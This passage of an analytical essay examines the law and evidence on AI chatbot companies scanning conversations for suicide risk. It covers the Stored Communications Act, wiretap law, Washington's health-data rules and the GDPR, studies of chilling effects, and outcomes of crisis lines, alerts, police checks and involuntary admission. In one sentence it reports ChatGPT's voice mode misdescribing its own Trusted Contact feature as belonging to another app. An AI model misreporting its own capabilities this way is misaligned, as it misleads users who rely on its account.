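The exception applies only to disclosures to the government. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could have told the police in Ithaca what Sophie Rottenberg had written about suicide, but it would probably have needed her consent to tell her parents, even though the police are more likely to turn a crisis into a confrontation. The Act places fewer limits on sharing information other than the contents of messages, so OpenAI might lawfully have asked her parents to check on her without saying why. But even telling them that she had talked about suicide would arguably have disclosed the contents of her messages. OpenAI's Trusted Contact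 feature largely avoids this problem because users agree in advance to have their contact notified.

A separate exception lets a provider give the police messages that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to relate to a crime. This exception fits poorly when a classifier was built to find those messages. Cheon and colleagues note that the Act also lets providers disclose messages to protect their own rights or property, but they excluded that exception from their criteria for justified referrals because it protects the company rather than people in danger.

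It is doubtful whether these rules apply to chatbots. Congress wrote the Act for services such as email, where a company carries or stores messages meant for someone else. A ChatGPT user, however, writes to a system that OpenAI runs. If OpenAI counts as the intended recipient, it can consent to disclosure without the user's agreement, much as a person who receives a letter can usually show it to anyone.

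OpenAI might instead count as a company that stores and processes data for its customers. But the Act protects that data only if the company isn't authorised to access it for any other purpose. A user could argue that safety scanning is part of the processing, but it is harder to argue that training new models on the conversations is. Under this reading, a company weakens the Act's protection of people's chats by giving itself more freedom to use them.

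Cheon and colleagues use the emergency exception as a benchmark without deciding whether the Act covers chatbots. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that it does. If the Act doesn't cover them, it doesn't require a company to have an emergency before making a referral, and users must rely on the company's published policies and any applicable state law.

Adam's Law doesn't require any action that violates federal law. If the Stored Communications Act forbade a company from telling an unlinked parent about a child's messages, California's duty to notify that parent would not apply.

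### Wiretap claims

Federal and state wiretap laws prohibit secretly intercepting other people's communications. The federal law generally allows interception if one party to the conversation consents, while California's law usually requires consent from everyone. A company that runs a chatbot can argue that it isn't eavesdropping because it is a party to the conversation.

This defence is weaker when another company does the scanning. In Ambriz v. Google (2025), callers to other companies' customer service lines sued Google because its software had analysed their calls. A federal judge in California let the case proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as training its models. Under that reasoning, a small chatbot company that sends users' messages to an outside crisis-detection service should get clear consent or forbid the service from using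 the messages for anything else. California allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which could ruin a company with many users.

OpenAI and Anthropic face less risk when they scan conversations with their own software than when they use an outside service. That service adds another recipient and another place where the messages could leak, though users may not care which company owns the classifier.

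### Detecting suicidal intent where the law restricts inferring it

Washington will have both kinds of law from 1 January 2027. HB 2225 will require companies to detect suicidal users, while the state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 restricts how companies outside the health system, most of which HIPAA doesn't cover, use health information. The Act protects mental health information even when an algorithm inferred it from other data, and it treats making the inference as collecting the information. A company must either get the person's consent for a specific purpose or show that the collection is necessary to provide something the person requested. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

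Suppose that in December 2027 a woman in Seattle writes to a companion chatbot, "I don't think I'll be here at Christmas," and the classifier gives the message a high score for suicidal intent. That score is probably health data under the Act, as Hanson's analysis suggests, even if she meant she would be travelling.

The company could have asked her to consent to this at sign-up. But if she had refused, it couldn't have switched detection off for her, because HB 2225 doesn't allow it to offer the chatbot without a protocol. It would have had to turn her away or find another legal basis.

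The company has a better argument, which is that scanning is necessary to provide the companion chatbot the user requested, because it can't lawfully provide one in Washington without detecting suicidal talk. A court would also be reluctant to conclude that the legislature required something in 2026 that it had already prohibited in 2023. But this argument covers only what HB 2225 requires, so it weakens as the company uses the risk score for more purposes.

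| What the company does | Does HB 2225 require it? | Likely basis under the My Health My Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the message and shows her the 988 number | Yes | Necessary for the service she asked for |
| Has an employee read the conversation | No, an automated response is enough | Uncertain; her consent would be safer |
| Keeps her score for years | No | Her consent |
| Uses her message to train a better classifier | No | Her consent |
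| Tells a friend | No | Her separate consent to sharing |

The Act's exemptions are of little use to a company that wants to help a suicidal user. They allow companies to use health data to prevent or respond to security incidents, fraud, harassment and illegal activity. That would cover reporting a user who threatens to shoot someone, but suicide is not a crime in Washington.

Connecticut's general privacy law handles the conflict better. It also restricts the use of sensitive health data, but it lets companies comply with other laws and take immediate steps to protect someone's life or physical safety. A company required to detect suicidal users in Connecticut could rely on the first exception to show a crisis notice, and perhaps on the second to call for help. Neither exception would clearly justify keeping a user flagged after the crisis had passed.

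Washington could remove most of the uncertainty by explicitly allowing the inference needed for a crisis notice and requiring companies to delete it soon afterwards. Hanson similarly wants lawmakers to clarify which practices are safe for companies trying to protect both safety and privacy. She also suggests having people review cases that software may miss. That could help someone who never states their intent outright, but it would expose many more conversations than HB 2225 requires.

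Laws such as Vermont's H 814 let people revoke their consent, which Hanson thinks could widen the gaps that refusals leave in training data. Removing identifying details instead is also difficult. Under HIPAA, a health provider can de-identify records by deleting 18 kinds of identifier, but this often removes the context a model needs to learn from. If developers keep that context, distinctive phrases may let someone work out who wrote them.

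### Health data in the European Union

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. It prohibits processing data about a person's health unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Health data includes information that reveals someone's mental health, and the EU's highest court interprets the category broadly. In 2024 it ruled that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy were health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else. A score for suicidal intent would very likely qualify, however uncertain the score was. A company that scored its users would arguably be processing health data about all of them, including the great majority who are not suicidal.

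Explicit consent is the most obvious exception, but it works poorly for routine scanning. The GDPR requires consent to be a real choice and as easy to withdraw as to give. If a company requires users to accept scanning to use the chatbot, regulators may conclude that their consent isn't freely given. If scanning is optional, the people most at risk can decline it or withdraw their consent, as with Trusted Contact.

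The "vital interests" exception covers protecting a person's life, but only when that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Most people typing to a chatbot, including suicidal ones, can still answer a request for consent.

The exception also applies too late to justify the scan. If a user wrote that they had taken an overdose and then stopped replying, a company could reasonably treat them as no longer able to consent, and call an ambulance. But when it scanned the message, it didn't know that anyone was in danger, so it would need another justification for scanning that user's conversations and everyone else's.

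Article 9 also allows health professionals bound by secrecy to process data for diagnosis and treatment, but a chatbot company's safety reviewers don't treat users. The exception for substantial public interest is more promising, though it requires EU or national law to authorise the processing and include safeguards. A country could pass a law that allowed automated detection to trigger a crisis notice but required a much stronger reason before anyone read the conversation.

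Britain, which kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, allows organisations to process health data without consent to protect children and adults at risk. There must be a substantial public interest, and either the organisation can't reasonably get consent or asking for it would undermine the protection. The rule best fits decisions about a particular person whom an organisation already has reason to worry about. A company would still have to explain why it was necessary to score millions of people who had given no sign of being at risk.

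Facebook avoided these questions in 2017 by leaving the EU out when it expanded its suicide-detection software to other countries.

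## Does scanning make people say less?

Scanning may defeat its own purpose if it makes users hide the signs a classifier looks for. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people say, search or ask less because they believe someone is watching.

The effect depends on what users believe companies do, and they may be wrong. Someone who has read about the Florida arrest may assume that every chatbot company reports suicidal users, and so not mention suicidal thoughts.

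The mildest way people could react to scanning is to keep using the chatbot but hold back, so that a man who would have written "I want to die" writes that he has had a rough week. A company could measure this by showing randomly chosen users a prominent notice that staff may read messages about suicide and contact someone. It could then compare their messages with those of users who saw no notice.

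Other people might stop asking for help altogether. To detect that, researchers would have to follow people who had stopped confiding in the chatbot and find out whether they told a friend, called a crisis line or told nobody. Users might also move to a service with no safeguards, such as a model that runs on their own computer. If they do, use of such services should rise among people who have just learned about the monitoring.

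Even the mildest reaction would make flags less accurate. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1.8 million suicidal users a week, about 12% of the classifier's flags were correct. Suppose 30% of those users stopped writing anything the classifier could catch, while everyone else wrote as before. The classifier would find nearly half a million fewer suicidal users each week, and only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

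### Experiments with chatbots

No published experiment appears to have tested how telling people that a chatbot is monitoring them for signs of a crisis affects what they actually write. The closest studies test other privacy features, and several record only what people say they would do or how they feel.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant rated, on a seven-point scale, how four of nine privacy controls would change their willingness to use a chatbot for a problem such as anxiety or low mood. The options to delete a conversation or a whole account were rated highest. Compared with deleting a conversation, the odds of a higher rating were 69% lower for a setting that keeps conversations out of the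 model's training, and 75% lower for one that runs the chatbot on the user's own device.

This was partly because many participants didn't understand those two settings. But the training setting also made people aware of a use of their conversations they had not considered, and it ranked last for how protected they felt. A notice about crisis monitoring might have the same effect. One participant already feared that being too honest about mental health "could lead to the police showing up at your house".

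None of the nine controls concerned crisis monitoring, and participants rated imaginary chatbots. The survey also left out people who avoid confiding in chatbots, some of whom may do so because of privacy concerns.

People can feel more comfortable with a chatbot that says it will forget them. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), people talked to a chatbot on two days. It introduced itself to some as a friendly stranger who would not remember them, and to others as a companion who would. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger. When it was about hobbies, comfort did not differ significantly, and people enjoyed the companion more.

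The researchers stored everyone's messages, so the difference in how people felt came from the chatbot's description of itself. This is a problem for detecting mania, which requires a memory of earlier conversations. But the experiment tested the effect of memory, and the chatbot didn't mention staff or alerts.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reports a small experiment in which ten people used a chatbot to complete set tasks. Without a privacy panel, eight of them showed no sign of thinking about sensitive information and shared most of what was in their task material. When a panel pointed out sensitive details in their messages, some began leaving details out themselves, but they made little effort to protect anything the panel had not flagged. A reminder can therefore change what people type, although these participants were handling invented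 details about other people rather than revealing anything of their own.

In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic, and some of them could edit the transcript afterwards. Those who edited with an AI's help disclosed fewer identifying details, and their interviews remained as useful to the researchers. They seem to have hidden more about their identities than about their experiences. Because they edited only after the interview, the experiment can't show whether they would have said less if they had been thinking about a reader from the start.

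Some people already censor themselves. In a Reddit post collected for *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), a user advised others to stick to general terms and "avoid discussing your deeper issues too openly". This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it produces the vague language that classifiers handle worst. Reddit posts can't show how many people follow such advice.

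*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* reports a survey in which 21.3% of participants had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that if a hospital admitted them, nobody would be there to watch their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. People like this have the most reason to say less if they learn that the chatbot's owner may contact someone, because they went to a chatbot because they didn't want anyone to intervene.

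### When an honest answer leads to a phone call

The closest parallel to crisis monitoring is suicide research in which scientists ask people about their thoughts several times a day and step in if the answers look dangerous. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, studied 94 people who had thought about killing themselves in the previous six months. For 30 days, participants answered three short surveys a day on their phones. If someone rated their active suicidal thoughts at 3 or more out of 5, a researcher tried to phone them within 12 hours to assess the risk.

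The researchers had explained this procedure and the limits of confidentiality beforehand. Participants later commonly reported both hiding their suicidal thoughts and rating them lower than they really were. The reasons they could choose from included not wanting the call and fearing the police or involuntary hospitalisation. Some said it would have been easier to be honest if they could have opted out of the calls or known more about what triggered a call.

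Knorr and Ammerman also describe an earlier study in which people kept completing surveys after researchers had intervened, but commonly understated their suicidal intent to stay below the level that would prompt another intervention. Researchers could not have detected this effect of monitoring by counting completed surveys alone.

Research on anonymity similarly suggests that people may be willing to take part in a survey but not to tell the truth. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, researchers mailed questionnaires about sexual assault, trauma and mental health to 324 male veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. Between 56% and 63% replied, with no detectable difference between anonymous and potentially identifiable versions. But according to *The Airman's Edge Project*, earlier research found that people, especially military personnel, are more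 likely to underreport suicidal thoughts when their answers can identify them.

The phone study doesn't show how much of the hiding the calls caused, because it had no comparison group that answered the same surveys without the prospect of a call. Some people would have hidden their thoughts anyway. Hiding suicidal thoughts is also easier on a survey, where a person can choose a 2 instead of a 3, than in a long conversation about their life. Chatbot users also have a reason to be honest, because if they leave out the worst part, the reply won't address it.

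In other ways, chatbot users have more to fear. The people in the study knew that a trained researcher would call, and that nobody would take further steps if they didn't answer. Cheon and colleagues found that no company publishes what determines a referral, so a ChatGPT or Claude user doesn't know which words would prompt a response or who would respond.

### What patients hide from clinicians

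In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues tested how much exceptions to a doctor's promise of confidentiality matter. Their randomised trial included 562 students at three high schools in California. Each student listened to a recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

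Among students who heard a promise of confidentiality, whether complete or with exceptions, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The promises had a larger effect on whether students would go back to the doctor: 72% would after a complete promise, 62% after a promise with exceptions and 53% after no promise.

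A company that scans conversations and sometimes reports them can't honestly promise complete confidentiality. The trial suggests that admitting to exceptions would put off some users, but not most. It also suggests that explaining the exceptions is no worse than saying nothing and may be better, although the gap between 62% and 53% could be chance in groups of this size. This is more encouraging than the survey by Kwesi and colleagues, where explaining the training setting seemed to create a new worry. The results may differ because the students already expected a doctor to keep secrets, so the exceptions came with a reassurance.

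The students were answering a questionnaire about a fictional appointment, so they might have behaved differently in a real one. Still, other research also suggests that teenagers care a great deal about whether their parents find out. In *Confidentiality in health care*, a survey of 1,295 high school students, 25% said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might learn of it. In *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, teenagers whose health-care provider had told a parent about their self-harm or suicidal thoughts without involving them expected to disclose less in future. This is only a correlation, and teenagers who get on badly with their parents may be more likely to report both.

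Adults often fear that disclosing suicidal thoughts will get them hospitalised against their will. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even for mild thoughts. Fewer cited shame. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

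Everyone in this sample had already hidden suicidal thoughts, so the study shows why people hide them but not how often. A rough estimate comes from an earlier study by the same researchers, in which 31% of patients had lied to or misled their therapists about suicidal thoughts at least once, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. *Non-disclosing youth*, an Australian survey of 513 young people who had been in therapy, reports in its summary that 39% had never told their clinician about such thoughts. Their most common reason was concern that the clinician would not keep the thoughts confidential.

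People may also hide more than they need to because they don't know the rules. One university student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a counsellor because they were studying outside their home state and weren't sure of the local reporting laws. Blanchard and Farber suspected that clients had exaggerated ideas of what would get them hospitalised, and recommended explaining the real triggers. A company could do the same by publishing its threshold, although people who knew it could write just below it, as some participants did in the phone surveys.

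Fear is only one reason people don't report suicidal thoughts. For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* (2018), Richards and colleagues interviewed 26 patients who had attempted suicide within 60 days of telling a health provider on a questionnaire that they had no thoughts of self-harm. Many said this was true when they answered. About a third had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several of those attempts were unplanned. Others had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control of what happened next. One man imagined that staff would "handcuff me and send off a whole bunch of sirens". Stronger privacy might have helped him to speak, but it would not have changed the answers of patients who had no such thoughts at the time.

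Users should have less reason to fear a chatbot company than a psychiatrist, because the company can't commit anyone to hospital. But it can call the police, who can take a person there. A user who has heard only that "the AI reports people" is unlikely to distinguish the company's powers from a psychiatrist's.

People also tell software things they won't tell a person, so scanning puts more disclosures at risk. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some may have felt better by then. But if most were hiding their suicidal thoughts from the interviewer, people could also tell an app less once they knew staff were reading their answers.

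Crisis-line volunteers interviewed for *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* said that people at high risk often abruptly end a text conversation when asked for their surname or address, which the service needs to send help. One volunteer thought they feared the service would call the police, an ambulance or their school. This evidence comes from recollections rather than counts, but it describes behaviour in real emergencies. OpenAI's Trusted Contact warning comes at a similar moment in a conversation.

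### Homicides under duty-to-warn laws

If fear of disclosure keeps dangerous people out of treatment, a law meant to protect victims could lead to more deaths. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). After the Tarasoff ruling, American states adopted duties to warn at different times and in different forms, so Edwards could compare changes in homicide rates in states that introduced a duty with changes elsewhere. The comparison used a fixed-effects model, which controls for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year.

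Edwards estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients might avoid therapy or keep violent thoughts to themselves, and therapists might avoid patients who seem dangerous, so therapists would have fewer chances to talk patients out of violence.

The estimate is probably too uncertain to settle the question. States did not adopt these laws at random, and a court or legislature may have acted because violence was already rising or after a notorious killing. Homicide also rose and fell sharply between the 1970s and the 1990s for reasons unrelated to therapy, such as the crack cocaine trade, that affected some states more than others. A fixed-effects model can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other things that changed in the same state at about the same time. Lawyers also disagree about which states have a mandatory duty, and classifying a few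 states differently could change the result.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In a state with 1,000 homicides a year, a 5% increase means 50 more killings. For the law to cause them, at least 50 people a year would have to be ready to kill, avoid honest treatment because of the law, and be people whom therapy would otherwise have stopped. Many homicides grow out of arguments, robberies or gang disputes among people who were never likely to see a therapist.

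For chatbots, the study's mechanism is more useful than its number. Keeping quiet does harm when speaking would have led to help. A violent man who stops confiding in a therapist loses a trained person who might have calmed him. If he stops confiding in a chatbot, he may lose much less, and if the chatbot was encouraging him, he may even be better off. The study also concerns violence, so it is not direct evidence about whether scanning prevents suicides.

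### Searches after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting data from Google and other internet companies. Millions of people suddenly had reason to think the government could see what they read and searched for, so researchers could compare their behaviour before and after the news.

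*Chilling Effects* (2016), by the law professor Jonathon Penney, tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by roughly 20–30%, depending on the measure, after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, and had not recovered by the end of the period. Other groups of articles less likely to worry readers did not show the same drop.

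The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may explain part of this. It probably raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the following months look low by comparison. Page views also don't show who the readers were, so Penney could not tell whether people were frightened, had lost interest or were reading about the same subjects elsewhere.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used broader data in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017). They asked people to rate search terms by how much trouble each might cause with the government, or how embarrassing it would be if someone they knew found out. They tracked Google searches for those terms in the United States and 40 other countries. Searches fell most for terms rated sensitive in both ways, and in some countries searches about health fell too.

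The health result is especially relevant because nobody had suggested that the NSA was interested in people's illnesses. If people cut back on medical searches because of a spying scandal, they might also talk less about depression to a chatbot after reading that its maker had reported a threat of violence. But Google's data show only the relative popularity of a search term, so we can't tell from them whether people gave up looking, used another search engine or chose different words. A suicidal person who gave up could go without help, while one who searched another way could still find it.

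Unlike most research on chatbots, these studies record behaviour, and they cover ordinary people who were doing nothing illegal. But they are limited as a guide to chatbots, because someone who can't sleep for thinking about death has a much stronger reason to keep typing than a curious reader has to open an article about car bombs. The studies also concern surveillance by a government agency, and people may feel differently about being watched by a company whose product they chose.

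### Why many people keep confiding

ChatGPT's growth doesn't rule out a large chilling effect among users in crisis. Its weekly audience grew by about half in roughly the year after OpenAI first described its referrals to the police. But if half of the 0.15% of users whose messages suggest suicidal planning or intent left the service completely, that audience would shrink by less than 0.1%, and nobody outside the company would notice.

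OpenAI could look for signs that people are saying less by repeating its 2025 estimate, with the same method, for the months before and after a widely reported arrest. A lower estimate after the arrest wouldn't prove that people were holding back, since distress also varies with the season and the news, but a sharp drop immediately afterwards would be hard to explain otherwise.

The people Vecchione and colleagues followed mostly kept using chatbots for support despite their privacy worries, which is good evidence that some people will accept a risk to get help. But the researchers recruited only people who already used a chatbot for support every week, so they missed anyone whom privacy worries had already driven away. People can also keep using a chatbot while telling it less.

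The interviews on privacy beliefs showed that many users don't know anyone might read their conversations, so they can't react to the monitoring. Studies of today's users may therefore underestimate how much people will hold back as more arrests reach the news, or as laws make companies publish their crisis protocols.

In the survey by Kwesi and colleagues, 59 of the 354 participants believed that no privacy control could really protect them. Some of these people have already decided to say less, even without a new monitoring notice. One of them shares online only what they would be comfortable with everyone on the planet knowing.

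Little evidence so far suggests that people are moving to services with no safeguards. Of the participants in that survey who rated on-device processing, only 4% had used it for emotional conversations, and many people misunderstood what it was. Running a private model also takes some technical skill, though switching to a companion app with weak monitoring does not. Some users choose a chatbot for privacy, as those who preferred Claude did, but nobody seems to have tracked whether people in crisis switch after learning about monitoring.

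Some people would welcome scanning. Participants in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* rated the importance of crisis detection at 4.16 out of 5 on average, slightly above emotional warmth, and rated honesty about the limits of privacy even higher. When they ranked six possible replies to a statement about suicide, 21.8% put an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% put it last.

The people at greatest risk were again the least keen on escalation. On average, people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked crisis resources and human contact 1.30 places above replies that continued the conversation. The gap was 0.54 places among people who had had such thoughts, and only 0.07 among people with two or more signs of high risk. But respondents were ranking replies to an imaginary message, and the survey didn't test whether those who ranked human contact last would write less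 if they knew it could happen.

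## Does intervening help the people who are flagged?

A company could defend reading and reporting suicidal users' messages by arguing that people who don't want intervention may still benefit from it, but this defense works only if the response helps them. Responses range from showing a phone number on a screen to keeping someone in a locked ward for several days, and the evidence for them also varies widely.

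### What the companies have published

No chatbot company appears to have published what happened to users after an alert or a referral. OpenAI says its police referrals helped disrupt violent plots, but it cited only two cases, and neither was mainly about suicide. It has promised to share "meaningful findings" from early 2027, which, as Rijo points out, lets the company decide which findings are meaningful.

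There is even less evidence on alerts. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), OpenAI reported "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers. When an NPR producer opened a new account, nothing during sign-up mentioned the feature. When she asked the chatbot's voice mode about the feature, it suggested that she was thinking of another app.

For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but the parents received no alerts. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for children. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across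 450 Prompts* (2026).

An account with no history may not resemble the account of a real child in trouble, so the true rate of missed crises could be lower. But if the result holds for real teenagers, their families are accepting the scanning for little protection in return.

### Crisis lines

The best evidence for crisis lines comes from the United States, which launched the short number 988 in July 2022. Vishal Patel and two colleagues used death records since 1999 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without 988. They projected 39,901 deaths by December 2024 but counted 35,529, which is 11% fewer, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*.

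Part of that gap probably has other causes, because US suicide rates were already falling and the projection may have been too high. Comparing states is more informative. The Miami Herald reports that deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the ten states where 988 calls rose most, and 10.6% below it in the ten with the lowest uptake. If the second figure mostly reflects the general decline, heavy use of the line accounts for a further reduction of about 8 percentage points. Even this could overstate the line's effect, because states that promoted 988 may also have improved other services. However, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) notes that the researchers found no similar change in England, which had no comparable line.

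A banner in a chat helps only if the person acts on it. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock tested whether people do in *Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform* (2019). They worked with Koko, a peer-support app whose classifiers picked out posts that suggested a crisis. Only 21.8% of the people in crisis said they were very likely to use the services the app suggested. Common reasons for not using them were that people just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

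The app then gave a randomly chosen group a short automated exchange that addressed such reasons. Among people who answered a follow-up some hours later, those who had received the exchange were 23% more likely to have used a crisis service. More than half never answered, and the trial didn't measure survival. Still, it is probably the closest published test of what a chatbot company does when it shows a user a crisis line's number, and the increase didn't depend on an employee reading anyone's posts.

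Some clinicians think giving someone a hotline number isn't enough. ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg the 988 number, but nobody knows whether she called. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess suicide risk. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the "warm handoff", in which a provider directly introduces a patient to the next source of care. They cite research that found it significantly more effective than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

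The value of a referral also depends on the service it leads to. In 2025 the US government closed the 988 crisis line's specialised service for LGBTQ+ young people, which had handled about 10% of the line's contacts, according to AJMC (2026). Officials said in April 2026 that they were restoring it.

Calling a crisis line also carries a privacy risk, because counsellors can send emergency services without the caller's agreement. The US government says that fewer than 2% of calls to 988 involve emergency services at all. But in a study of 491 calls from people at imminent risk, counsellors sent help without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of them (Gould et al., 2016). Unlike a chatbot company's reviewer, though, a counsellor can first ask what the caller means and try to agree on a plan.

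### A friend or relative

Nobody seems to have tested whether a brief alert like OpenAI's helps the person it concerns. The most encouraging related evidence comes from Cheryl King and colleagues' trial of the Youth-Nominated Support Team with 448 teenagers in hospital for suicidal thoughts or attempts. Half of the teenagers named up to four trusted adults. Staff taught these adults about the teenager's condition and treatment, then phoned them weekly for three months.

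King and colleagues checked death records 11 to 14 years later. Two of the 223 teenagers with support teams had died, compared with 13 of the 225 who received only usual care. This is a striking difference, but the researchers hadn't designed the trial to measure deaths, and the numbers are small. The programme also had little effect on suicidal thoughts at the time, so it is hard to explain how it could have prevented so many deaths.

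Like this programme, Trusted Contact lets users choose the person who will support them. But the adults in the trial had training and three months of professional support, while a ChatGPT contact gets a short message and a link to advice. That contact may be a flatmate who is frightened and has never talked to anyone about suicide.

Some people at risk want the option of naming someone while they are thinking clearly. NPR reports that the idea appealed to members of peer-support groups who had lived with suicidal thoughts and took part in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside. But they had already learned to rely on other people in a crisis. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubted that a nudge from a chatbot would persuade people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts.

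When the contact is a parent, an alert can start a search for treatment, but treatments for suicidal young people have a disappointing record. *Efficacy of interventions for suicide and self-injury in children and adolescents*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found no statistically significant effect on suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths, though it had only six results on deaths, too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit. *Suicide Prevention in Youth*, a 2025 review, found no effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts in recent large trials, although one phone app seemed to help teenagers who had recently made an attempt. A parent who learns of the danger can also do things these trials didn't test, such as locking up a gun or staying at home that night.

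### Police welfare checks

In a welfare check, police visit someone to find out whether they are safe. Officers sometimes arrive during a suicide attempt and save the person's life. But no study seems to have compared people who received a visit with similar people who didn't, so the average effect is unknown.

The Washington Post identified 178 people whom US police shot dead between 2019 and 2021 after someone called for help on their behalf. Officers make a great many welfare checks, so the risk in any one visit is very low. But people with direct experience of such interventions told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency visits are especially fraught for minority groups who face more police violence.

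A visit can also end in hospital. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a relative who wants a doctor to evaluate someone for involuntary commitment must first get approval from a county official, who turns down about one request in six. Police officers don't need this approval, so a chatbot company that calls the police there could set off an evaluation with less outside scrutiny than a relative's request would get.

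### Involuntary hospital admission

The strongest study of what happens next comes from the same county. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examined 16,630 evaluations that doctors carried out for involuntary admission between June 2014 and the end of 2023. All the patients were adults under 65 being evaluated for the first time. Doctors admitted 78% of them, initially for up to five days.

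Doctors try to admit the patients in most danger, so simply comparing admitted and released patients would mislead. Emanuel and colleagues instead compared patients of strict doctors, who admit more people, with patients of lenient ones. Emergency departments assign the next urgent patient to the next free doctor, so which kind a patient sees is largely luck. Doctors near the lenient end admitted 64% of their patients, and those near the strict end admitted 93%. If the patients of strict doctors later do worse than otherwise similar patients of lenient ones, the extra admissions are the likely cause.

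This method measures the effect only on patients whom some doctors would admit and others would release, about 43% of the sample. The table shows the estimated outcomes for these patients within three months.

| Outcome | If released | If admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

On these figures, every 100 borderline admissions led to about one additional death. Emanuel and colleagues found that admission reduced people's employment and earnings and increased the number who ended up in homeless shelters. They found no sign that people received more outpatient care afterwards or were more likely to take their medication.

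These are preliminary findings from one county, and the deaths include accidental overdoses. The county also admits an unusually high share of the people it evaluates, perhaps partly because a mentally ill man opened fire at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Its borderline patients may therefore be less ill than borderline patients elsewhere, and have less to gain from a hospital stay. The study can't measure how admission affects people so ill that every doctor would admit them.

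The result is still a serious warning for chatbot companies. Every patient in the study had worried someone enough to bring them to an emergency department, where a doctor examined them in person. Even then, admission seems to have harmed the patients doctors disagreed about. Referring people because of ambiguous remarks such as "I don't think I'll be here at Christmas" would probably bring in more patients like these, along with some people who were never in danger.

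Research on US veterans suggests who might benefit from hospital admission. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis of almost 200,000 visits to emergency or urgent care by veterans who had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide. About 12% of patients attempted suicide in the following year, whether or not they had been admitted. But among those who had made an attempt within the past day, the risk was 7 to 10 percentage points lower for patients who were admitted. For most patients who had only suicidal thoughts, admission made no detectable difference. The researchers had to use statistical adjustments to account for differences between patients, so this is weaker evidence than the Pittsburgh study. Most users whom a chatbot company flags for suicide risk will presumably have only suicidal thoughts.

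Suicide risk is especially high in the weeks after discharge from involuntary psychiatric care. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) followed 72,275 people in Sweden who had been through such care. Of these, 2,104 died by suicide, only 38 of them during the hospital stay. The suicide rate in the first month after discharge was about four times the average over five years. This doesn't show that the hospital caused the deaths, since these patients were already very ill. But it does mean that a company can't count a user as saved because they were taken to hospital.

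The case for hospital admission is stronger for people with psychosis. According to *Beyond risk*, a 2025 review that is otherwise sceptical about admitting suicidal people, a hospital can stabilise someone in an acute psychotic episode and provide medication that is hard to arrange elsewhere. But chatbot companies' software is worse at recognising psychosis than suicidal language.

### Facebook's suicide detection

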